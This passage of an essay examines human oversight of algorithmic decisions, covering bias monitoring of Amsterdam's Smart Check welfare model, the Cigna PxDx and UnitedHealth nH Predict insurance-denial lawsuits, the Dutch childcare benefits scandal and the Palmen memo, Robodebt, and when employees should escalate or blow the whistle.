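To compare groups, the monitor has to know who belongs to each. The draft letter says that Amsterdam doesn't ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, or record it, so that this information can't influence the assessment. This protects applicants from prejudiced caseworkers but makes some kinds of discrimination much harder to find. Nationality is only a partial substitute for origin, because a test by nationality counts a Dutch citizen with Surinamese parents as Dutch.

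Sometimes group data are unavailable. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used a bias-detection tool designed for this situation. An organisation that can legally collect group data should keep them away from the people who decide cases, use them only for testing, and release only totals. Outsiders can also take part, as the journalists' audit shows. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned the totals.

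The monitor also needs to know which flags were wrong. If investigators check only flagged applications, she can calculate the false discovery rate but not the false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many unflagged applicants merited investigation. To estimate that number, she needs investigators to check a random sample of unflagged applications too. The draft letter describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to the checks prompted by suspicion, in the hope of revealing bias in the city's existing enforcement.

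An overseer must repeat the tests after launch. Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, passed the city's chosen test before the pilot and apparently failed it afterwards. An organisation that tested only beforehand would have kept believing the model was fair. Results can change because the applicants change, and the staff who judge whether a flag was right may change too.

Finally, she should publish the results, including the bad ones. Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists, giving them its code and several versions of the model. But its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, is less complete. It lists the model as out of use, yet still says that the model treats groups more equally than the old method on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it doesn't mention what happened in the pilot. The city should also have kept better records, because it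 could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis for the journalists.

### Fair selection for an unjust policy

Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home, so the selection-rate ratio between any two groups was exactly 1. The policy still intruded on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, so equal treatment between groups doesn't show that the treatment is justified.

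Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates thought the real problems were benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and the city's distrust of the people it was supposed to help. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. On this view, a bias test may do harm by making a bad policy look respectable.

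The city replied that national law obliges municipalities to punish people who break the rules, so it could not abandon enforcement. As long as the city selects people for investigation, how it selects them matters. A woman investigated needlessly because of her nationality suffers discrimination on top of the intrusion, and the critics' work on the larger problem would not remedy that. The objection therefore doesn't show that monitoring for bias is pointless, but it does show that a monitor who reports only ratios between groups omits an important fact, which is how often the model wrongly flags people. A model that wrongly flags 6 percent of every group has the same ratio as one that wrongly flags 60 percent.

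She should therefore report how many people the city investigated needlessly, and the stopping rule should limit that number as well as the gap between groups. According to the journalists' figures, a rule against increasing investigations would have ended the pilot whether or not the model was biased. Elected politicians should decide whether to investigate welfare applicants this way at all, and they need the monitor's figures before the pilot starts.

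## Health-insurance denials and reviews without time or authority

Amsterdam's officials had months to study their model and the authority to stop it. Two American lawsuits concern reviewers who allegedly lacked enough time or authority. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly signed denials in about a second each, and staff at a UnitedHealth subsidiary allegedly had to keep the length of patients' care close to what software had predicted. Both companies dispute these accounts, and no court has decided who is right. If the accounts are true, the reviewers could not do the job their titles implied, and it is unclear what they owed the patients instead.

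### Cigna's PxDx denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim was for a test or procedure not listed for the patient's diagnosis, software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

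One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 working days of eight hours each, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

The list saved money on tests that Cigna had previously paid for without question. In 2014 the company estimated that adding a test for nerve damage would produce more than 17,800 extra denials and save about $2.4 million a year, and it added the test. It also estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna told him that a $350 blood test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented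 deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because it reviewed these claims only after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", but he said Cigna had a right to deny these claims.

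PxDx may not count as AI. ProPublica describes it as software that compares codes with a list people wrote, and nothing suggests that it learns from data. The doctors owed patients much the same duties either way, because a doctor who signs without looking doesn't protect patients. The distinction matters more in law, because some statutes cover any software and others cover only certain kinds.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

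UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth, is closer to what people usually mean by AI. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people.

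Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals and knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate.

That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We can infer little from these about the other 99,800 cases, especially if people with strong cases appeal more often. Still, when nearly every appealed denial is reversed, the first review was probably poor. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports a reversal rate of 97 percent for appealed denials of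 nursing-home stays that naviHealth had processed.

The allegations about staff matter most in judging the reviewers. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth forced nurses and physicians to follow the prediction precisely. *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage* quotes the complaint as alleging that employees who deviated from the prediction were "disciplined and terminated". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted days.

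One percent of a twenty-day stay is about five hours, so the target left staff almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, staff could give one patient an extra week only by cutting a total of a week from other patients' stays. UnitedHealth replies in the same court report that physician medical directors, not AI, made the disputed decisions.

### Where the lawsuits stand

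Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the algorithm. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument, holding that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had only pushed a button.

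However, the court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, mainly because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also found, on the evidence before it, that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

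In February 2025, the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed five of the seven claims. The remaining two depend on whether the company kept to its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed deciding whether the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions (*Order*, 2026). The court did order UnitedHealth to hand over records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, and documents on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. These records should help show how much authority the staff really had.

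The Minnesota court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the software caused the rise. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

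### Signing for a judgement nobody made

If ProPublica's account is right, van Terheyden received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that his test was not medically necessary. He could reasonably assume that the doctor had considered whether he needed it. If she had not, the letter misled him, even if the denial was correct. A letter like this may also discourage appeals, since many patients will hesitate to argue with a doctor about medicine.

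A signature doesn't always mean that the signer checked the work behind it. A university president who signs 5,000 diplomas doesn't claim to have marked 5,000 exams, and graduates understand this. Cigna could argue that PxDx is similar, because doctors' expertise went into the coverage policy and the medical director only confirms that the policy applies. That argument would be good if the letter had said that the claim used the wrong code. But whether a test is medically necessary depends on the patient, and former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

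An honest denial letter would be easy to write. It would say that Cigna's policy doesn't cover this test for this diagnosis and that no doctor has read the patient's records, and it would explain how to request a doctor's review. Cigna says that its letters already named the policy and explained how to appeal. According to ProPublica's account, they left out what patients most needed to know when deciding whether to appeal, which was that no doctor had read their records.

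Medical codes of ethics support this view of signatures. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to make sure that documents they sign are not false or misleading, and to take reasonable steps to check the information in them. Under the American Medical Association's code, medical directors who make coverage decisions should apply a plan's guidelines evenhandedly and check that its way of making decisions is objective, consistent and flexible. A doctor who never sees a file can't be flexible, even if she is evenhanded, because she knows nothing that would justify an exception.

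### What an overloaded reviewer can still do

The doctors have a serious defence, which is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The medical director with 121,000 denials would have needed about 10,000 hours to review them at five minutes each. She had no duty to review them all properly, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for Cigna's staffing decisions.

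However, the defence excuses only her failure to review the claims. She also had a duty not to sign as though she had judged a claim when she hadn't, and she could have met it by not signing. Similarly, a surveyor with one minute per house, too little time to inspect the roof, can still decline to certify that it is sound.

Refusing to sign anything is the most drastic choice, but she could also have slowed down. At five minutes each, she would have got through about 3,800 claims in two months, or 3 percent of her total. The rest would have waited, leaving patients' bills unpaid, and her scorecard would have looked terrible. Slowing down therefore makes sense mainly as a way to force a conversation, and a reviewer who does it should tell her manager why before the figures come out.

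She could also have recorded what she had checked. A note saying "codes and policy only, file not opened" would have taken no time if the software added it to every denial. If the software had no space for it, she could have emailed the same statement to her manager each month. The note wouldn't have helped the patient directly unless it appeared in the denial letter, but it would have prevented anyone in the company from later claiming they thought she had read the files.

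When she escalates, evidence will help her more than a general complaint. She could pick fifty of her denials at random, review the files and count how many she would have approved. If she would have approved ten, the true share among all her denials could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent. Even 10 percent would mean around 12,000 wrong denials in two months. Her superiors might dispute some of her judgements, but they would have to look at the files to do so.

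They might also tell her that the lawyers had approved the process. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that some people there thought PxDx might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the legal department said it was OK. A doctor who heard this would have a fair excuse for believing that the process was lawful, but a weaker one for believing that patients understood it, since that is not a legal question and she knew what the letters said.

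A care coordinator working with nH Predict, by contrast, may have had time to study each patient but, if the allegations are true, had no authority to act on what she found. She could still disagree and face discipline, but how much she is obliged to risk depends partly on how much losing her job would harm her. A physician can probably find other work more easily than a junior coordinator with a family to support.

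Even so, before she applies the target, she can write down her own view without much sacrifice, for example that the patient still can't climb the stairs to his bedroom and needs another week, and add that she is ending his coverage on instruction. This makes it clear who decided and gives him something to use in an appeal. If her manager asks her to write that the patient is ready to go home when she thinks he isn't, she should refuse, because other people may rely on that statement to decide whether he is safe.

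### Complicity and the colleague who will sign instead

A reviewer who didn't design the process may still be complicit in it. Complicity is responsibility for taking part in a wrong that others plan or carry out. Its seriousness depends on what the person knew, how much she contributed and how easily she could have withdrawn. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for what they do together even if no single contribution makes a difference. For example, a bomber crew in a raid by hundreds of aircraft takes part in burning a city even if its own bombs don't change how much of the city burns.

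By this standard, Cigna's medical directors would be more deeply involved than most of its employees. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna could replace any one of its doctors, but it could not have lawfully issued the denials without doctors' signatures. The directors also knew how long they spent on each batch.

One objection to refusing is that someone else will do the work instead. Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in the 1970s, in which George, a chemist with a family and no job, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. Williams used the case to argue that a person's own commitments matter, and that George needn't simply do whatever leads to the best result.

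The reply is unusually strong in Cigna's case. If each signature takes 1.2 seconds, a colleague could sign two months of one doctor's denials in a working week, so one doctor's refusal would probably not have spared any patient a denial. But this shows only that refusing may achieve little. A misleading letter is still misleading even if somebody else would have sent it, and each doctor is answerable for what she tells patients under her own name.

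One doctor's refusal also makes it easier for the next to refuse, and a company that can easily replace one doctor would struggle to replace twenty. Written refusals leave evidence, and years later a court may order the company to hand over its personnel records, as the Minnesota court has done with some of UnitedHealth's.

The reply works better as an argument for staying in the job. A coordinator who stays and wins some patients an extra week may do more good than one who resigns and is replaced by someone who never questions the target. She can do this without signing anything false. But people can use the hope of reform to excuse almost any delay, so she should decide in advance how long she will wait. If she has shown her managers the evidence and nothing has changed after, say, three months, she is no longer reforming the process by staying.

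### Legal tests of a real review

Lawmakers have started to define what a reviewer must do beyond signing off. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to assess medical necessity, so it doesn't matter whether PxDx is AI. Only a physician or another competent, licensed health professional may deny care on medical grounds, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The tool also may not base its determination solely on group data, a rule that seems aimed at predictions like nH Predict's. But Medicare Advantage is a federal programme, and the Minnesota court has dismissed several state-law claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them.

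California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, covers dismissal and discipline by employers and takes effect in July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't do so or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

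British data protection law, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, says in guidance that this involvement must be more than token. Reviewers must weigh the recommendation, consider the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers don't meet these requirements, people gain the right to contest the decision and have a human look at it. The Act allows significant decisions that use health data to be solely automated only in narrow circumstances.

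Colorado puts the burden of proof on the organisation. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026. If a system produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the employer has departed from the system's output also counts.

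SB 947 covers employment, and the Colorado rules that Staney describes use hiring as their example, so applying them to an insurance claim is only a thought experiment. With that caution, a one-second signature does badly everywhere:

| Test | What makes a review real | One-second signature |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | A clinician considers the patient's history and circumstances | Fails, because nobody can read a history in a second |
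| SB 947 | A reviewer finds support for the output or sets it aside | Fails, because she has no time to look for support |
| UK law | A reviewer weighs the recommendation and can change it | Fails, so the decision is solely automated |
| Colorado | The organisation proves independent analysis, time, authority and expertise | The presumption of influence stands |

The tests are harder to apply if, as Cigna says, its doctors did look at the codes and the policy. The process would probably still violate SB 1120, since a diagnosis code conveys little about a patient's circumstances. Under SB 947, the result would depend on what "corroborate" means. A doctor who compares the codes with the list again can confirm that the software matched them correctly, but not that the patient didn't need the test. SmarterArticles raises a similar concern about managers who check a system's output against the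 system's own numbers. The word "corroborate" may also encourage reviewers to look for evidence that supports the machine, when they should look just as hard for evidence against it.

Time is also easier to test than authority. If UnitedHealth's staff really faced discipline for disagreeing, a physician could study a file for an hour, form her own opinion and still approve the predicted number of days. SB 1120 would do little about her case, because she did consider the patient. The British and Colorado tests are better here because they cover whether she could have decided otherwise. It is also sensible for Colorado to look at past disagreements, although an employer could stage a few harmless ones, and a reviewer with a very accurate tool might rarely have reason to disagree.

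Enforcement may be weak. SB 947 carries penalties of up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Staney reports that a court has paused enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant is suing Workday, which provides screening software, and not the employers that used it, for discrimination by race, age and disability. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants.

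Colorado's approach could help reviewers even if the state rarely brings a case. An employer that may have to prove its reviewers had enough time needs to know how long a proper review takes, and the reviewers can tell it. If a reviewer says she needs five minutes but gets ten seconds, she gives her employer a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to change her workload.

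## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and warnings inside an organisation

A reviewer who can't correct a fault can still report it to her managers, but that helps only if they act. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, told her managers that the office had treated about 300 parents unlawfully and should compensate them. The managers discussed her memo the next day, but two years later the parents were still waiting for compensation.

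They were among the victims of the childcare benefits scandal, which Amsterdam had hoped not to repeat with Smart Check. The authorities demanded benefits back from parents they had wrongly accused, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The office used an algorithm that discriminated by nationality, and people often blame it for the scandal, but it played no part in singling out the parents Palmen wrote about.

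### How the model chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards, so a mistake on the form can leave a parent with a large debt. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran a risk-classification model every month before it paid, to choose which new applications and changes staff should check by hand. It also used the model for housing benefit.

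*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains the method. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. It gave points for each indicator and converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. One employee told the regulator that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. That can't have been true throughout, because staff checked about 26,000 childcare applications in 80 months, or about 325 a month.

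One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign raised the score but couldn't produce a high score by itself. The office had some reason to look at nationality, since foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model took no account of whether they did. The regulator concluded that the office could have managed with less intrusive data and that it had discriminated without an objective justification. The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

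The employees who checked the selected applications didn't know why the system had picked each one, so they had no basis for questioning the selection. They could see an applicant's nationality in the benefits system, but not that it had helped to get the application selected. The model only chose cases, and employees ruled on the benefit, but they had little freedom in doing so. Officials told the consultancy PwC that staff often had to follow a strict decision tree, that most held junior posts, and that the teams handling cases had almost no legal expertise.

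### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the model. The organisation's press statement, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of people as a result of the system. But its list of questions and answers, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which fits the evidence better.

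Much of that evidence comes from the benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected nearly 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. About 5,500 of these people, or 7 percent, were later officially recognised as victims. That percentage probably understates the risk to parents, because most of the selected applications were for housing benefit and the compensation scheme is for parents. But a different check may have harmed some of the 5,500.

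The study also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, and found that staff had treated the two groups much alike. In the childcare sample, excluding a group chosen because they were known victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model had been recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 selected in another way. The researchers had grouped the files by outcome, so these numbers don't show how common harm was among everyone checked. They do suggest that the harm to parents came mostly from how the office handled a check, regardless of what had prompted it.

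This does not clear the model. The office was studying itself, although two professors reviewed the work. It did not examine whether each selection or decision was right, and its comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable. Staff also marked people more often for manual checks of every future change if the model had selected them (233 of 600 childcare files, against 186). A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma, which even-handed treatment after selection doesn't undo.

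The law itself caused much of the harm. Until March 2017 the highest administrative court held that parents who had not paid part of their own share of childcare costs lost the benefit for the whole year. The first parliamentary inquiry, in 2020, therefore criticised lawmakers and judges as well as officials. Strict rules may also have made the model look better than it was. Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the applications it selected. But if a missing receipt was enough reason to do so, and such cases went back into the training data, the model would have learned to select parents who were bad at paperwork.

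The tax authority also looked for fraud manually. In 2013, after a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits, it set up a team to investigate intermediaries such as childminding agencies. One of its cases, codenamed Hawaï, began with inspection reports about a single agency. The benefits office asked the agency's customers for proof that they were entitled to benefits, and stopped their payments before their time to reply had run out. Palmen's memo was about these parents. It was a warning about people applying rules badly, but it is relevant to the oversight of AI because a warning about a model would have had to go to the same managers.

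### What Palmen wrote and who read it

PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, traces the memo from one recipient to the next. Palmen had joined the benefits office in September 2016 to organise its legal expertise, and a member of the management team asked her to look into Hawaï. On 8 March 2017 the highest administrative court upheld a ruling that awarded one of the parents €7,112 for the first eight months of 2014. Palmen finished her advice two days later.

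She thought the office had started with a strong case against the agency and ruined it by using the wrong legal ground to stop the payments and leaving objections unanswered for two years. She called its conduct reprehensible. She advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation in a settlement where the parents would give up further appeals. She also asked how staff could have investigated without work instructions, and how the managers had come to approve an appeal to the highest court. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, was already investigating, and she warned that the matter would reach the responsible minister if the managers ignored him.

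Palmen sent the memo to one manager on 13 March, who forwarded it to another. The second manager replied that this would become "a particularly big issue" and that the director must hear of it at once, but also wanted to change a sentence in which Palmen had written that nobody had consulted her about the appeal and that she would have advised against it. In the new version, a different choice "could/should" have been made. By the next day, the director and the other four members of the management team had the memo.

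They discussed it briefly on 14 March, at an informal away day with no fixed agenda. They agreed to improve the office's procedures and to set up a working group to negotiate with the lawyer for some of the parents. So they didn't ignore Palmen, who attended some of the meetings. But the office insisted that each parent first prove her entitlement, while the lawyer wanted one sum for all her clients and pointed out that the office had not read evidence sent in earlier. The lawyer suspended the talks in June and, after a second attempt, broke them off in September. When a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, debated the memo years later, its chair said that the advice had not been followed.

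The working group's one good objection was that a settlement without any right of appeal would be bad for the parents. The group could have offered a settlement that kept that right, but it went back to demanding documents. The director did not tell the head of the tax authority about the memo, because he wanted to wait for the Ombudsman's findings. The Ombudsman's report in August was highly critical, but the parents still got no compensation.

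### How the memo surfaced

Nobody had sent the memo to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the archive. It had no date, signature or addressee. In June 2019 a new internal review found that the Hawaï investigation had been unsound from the start. Menno Snel, the state secretary (a junior minister), asked whether anyone had expressed doubts before. A colleague asked Palmen, who had left the office in May 2017, and she sent the memo again that day.

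Officials mentioned the memo in a draft fact sheet, which they replaced three days later. PwC found no clear explanation for the replacement. One official asked another not to circulate the memo or save it in the ministry's document system, and later said this was to keep the reconstruction of events clean. In August 2020, when the first parliamentary inquiry asked for documents, Palmen submitted the memo herself. The ministry employee collecting the documents held it back because managers had never passed it up to the deputy head of the tax authority or anyone more senior. It came to light only because members of parliament noticed a reference to it in the old draft fact sheet. They received a redacted copy in October 2020 and the full text in December.

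The government admitted the following month that acting on the advice could have spared people, at least the 300 or so parents in the case, a great deal of suffering.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation, not AI. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the software divided the year's earnings by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income. Averaging gave her A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so she appeared to have hidden earnings while claiming. She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

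In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that it was producing false debts, and in early 2017 she wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, with her objections. Officials discussed the objections with her but continued the scheme. It ended only in November 2019, as the government was conceding a court case.

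Australia has gone further than the Netherlands in judging individual officials. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 and referred several people to other bodies. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that twelve current and former public servants had together breached the code of conduct 97 times. It named Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon. Campbell's breaches included responding inadequately to whistleblowers and allowing a culture in which staff could not raise problems. Neither woman could be punished because both had left the public service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. PwC's brief in the Dutch case, by contrast, excluded any judgement on individual employees.

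### When to go outside

Palmen and Taylor both kept their warnings inside the organisation. In the early 1980s the philosopher Richard De George, with engineers and dangerous products in mind, set out when an employee may go further. She may report externally if the organisation's product or policy will seriously harm the public, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the internal channels, up to the board if necessary. She is obliged to report externally only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to her.

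Michael Davis objected in 1996 that this makes whistleblowers sound like passers-by who attempt a rescue. Most are insiders, and many fail to prevent anything, so on De George's view few would have had a duty to speak. Davis thinks the duty comes from avoiding complicity. On his account, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she is a voluntary member of the organisation, she believes it is doing serious wrong, and she believes her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true, but the duty does not depend on whether speaking out is likely to succeed.

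The two theories give different answers about Palmen and about a junior caseworker who handled files in the same office:

| Condition | Palmen in spring 2017 | A junior caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Yes | Yes, though she sees only her own files |
| Internal channels exhausted | No, since nobody above the director had heard | No, unless she has gone past her team leader |
| Convincing documents | Yes, including a court ruling | Only if she has kept a record |
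| A good chance of success | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Own work contributes to the wrong | Hardly | Directly |

By De George's criteria, Palmen was not yet entitled to go public in March 2017. That seems right, because her managers had taken the memo seriously and given her a part in the response. The obvious next step was to write to the head of the tax authority. She could also have offered her analysis to the Ombudsman, who had asked the office for its work instructions. Giving evidence to an official who is already investigating is a much smaller step than going to a newspaper, and De George's criteria don't distinguish well between the two.

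Davis's theory requires even less of her, because her work was an attempt to correct the wrong and she contributed nothing to the wrong after she left. This looks like a weakness in the theory, since someone who knows that hundreds of families are being treated unlawfully still knows it after changing jobs. Her knowledge gave her some duty to make sure somebody with authority had the facts. But it would be unfair to blame her for not doing more, when she had told five people whose job it was to act.

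For the caseworker, Davis is the better guide. She couldn't see how the model worked, but she could still see that something was wrong. In some of the office's procedures, staff stopped a parent's benefit on the day they sent a reminder, although the law required them to wait until the deadline in the letter had passed. Anyone who sent such a letter could see that the benefit had been stopped before the deadline. If she keeps doing this after she understands it, she is taking part. She should ask her team leader for the legal basis, in writing if she can, and stop sending the letters if there isn't one. If nothing changes, she has good reason to go to the Ombudsman. It is less clear whether she is obliged to when she could lose her job, and Davis is too quick to leave that risk out.

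### Loyalty, secrecy and the risk of being wrong

Out of loyalty, an employee should tell her managers about a problem first and give them time to fix it, but she doesn't owe them silence, especially in a tax office, where she works for the public. How long she should wait depends on what is happening to people in the meantime. Parents without childcare benefit can lose their jobs within weeks, so waiting six months would be hard to defend.

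Confidentiality is a stronger reason for care, because the files contain families' finances. But a caseworker can usually describe a practice without naming anyone, and a regulator can demand the files. In April 2017 an informant told the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the benefits office was recording Dutch applicants' second nationalities in spreadsheets. In July the tax authority told the regulator that it held no such data. The regulator reported that the director of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that this was incorrect. It published its findings in July 2020 and imposed a fine in December 2021. The informant's report worked, but it took more than four years, and going to a newspaper might have been faster.

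A person who reports externally may also be mistaken. Palmen was right about the law, but she seems to have overestimated the strength of the original case against the agency. The 2019 review found that this case had never been properly made. If she had gone to the press in 2017, she might have repeated an unproven accusation of fraud. People who report externally should therefore separate what they saw from what they infer, and prefer a recipient who can check their claims.

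The personal harm to Palmen is easy to overstate. She left partly because managers had moved her post further down the organisation, but according to PwC they had decided this around the turn of the year, before she wrote the memo. She later became a state secretary. Caseworkers, like naviHealth's junior care coordinators, have more to lose, which is a reason to give them the kind of legal protection some lawmakers are now extending to staff of AI companies. It is also a reason to expect more of people in safer positions. The manager who immediately saw how serious the memo was could have sent it to more senior managers with far less risk than anyone below.

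### What an escalation channel needs

People in the office listened to Palmen, but no procedure obliged them to answer her. The most basic requirement is a register that gives each warning a number, a date and a named person responsible for it, so that the warning isn't lost when those at the meeting forget it or the person who gave it leaves.

The people who decide how to respond to a warning should not be the ones it criticises. In her memo, Palmen questioned how the management team had approved the appeal. That team then decided what to do with the memo, and one member softened the wording. A legal adviser in her position should be able to send her own text to someone outside the line of command, such as the ministry's legal department.

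She should also receive a written answer to each recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for any refusal. If the managers had written that they were rejecting the settlement because it removed the right of appeal, Palmen could have proposed one that kept it. If someone warns that the organisation is harming people unlawfully, the managers should suspend the practice, as far as the law allows, until they have answered. In this case, they would have paused debt recovery from about 300 families, which would have cost the state very little.

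Caseworkers need someone to collect their reports, because each of them sees only a few cases. Someone who received forty complaints about deadlines from six teams would have evidence of an unlawful practice, whereas a single complaint looks like a mistake. The same person could have noticed if caseworkers kept finding foreign applicants at the top of the pile, and could have asked the model's developers why. The organisation should also tell staff which indicators raised a score, since they can't report faults in indicators they aren't allowed to see.

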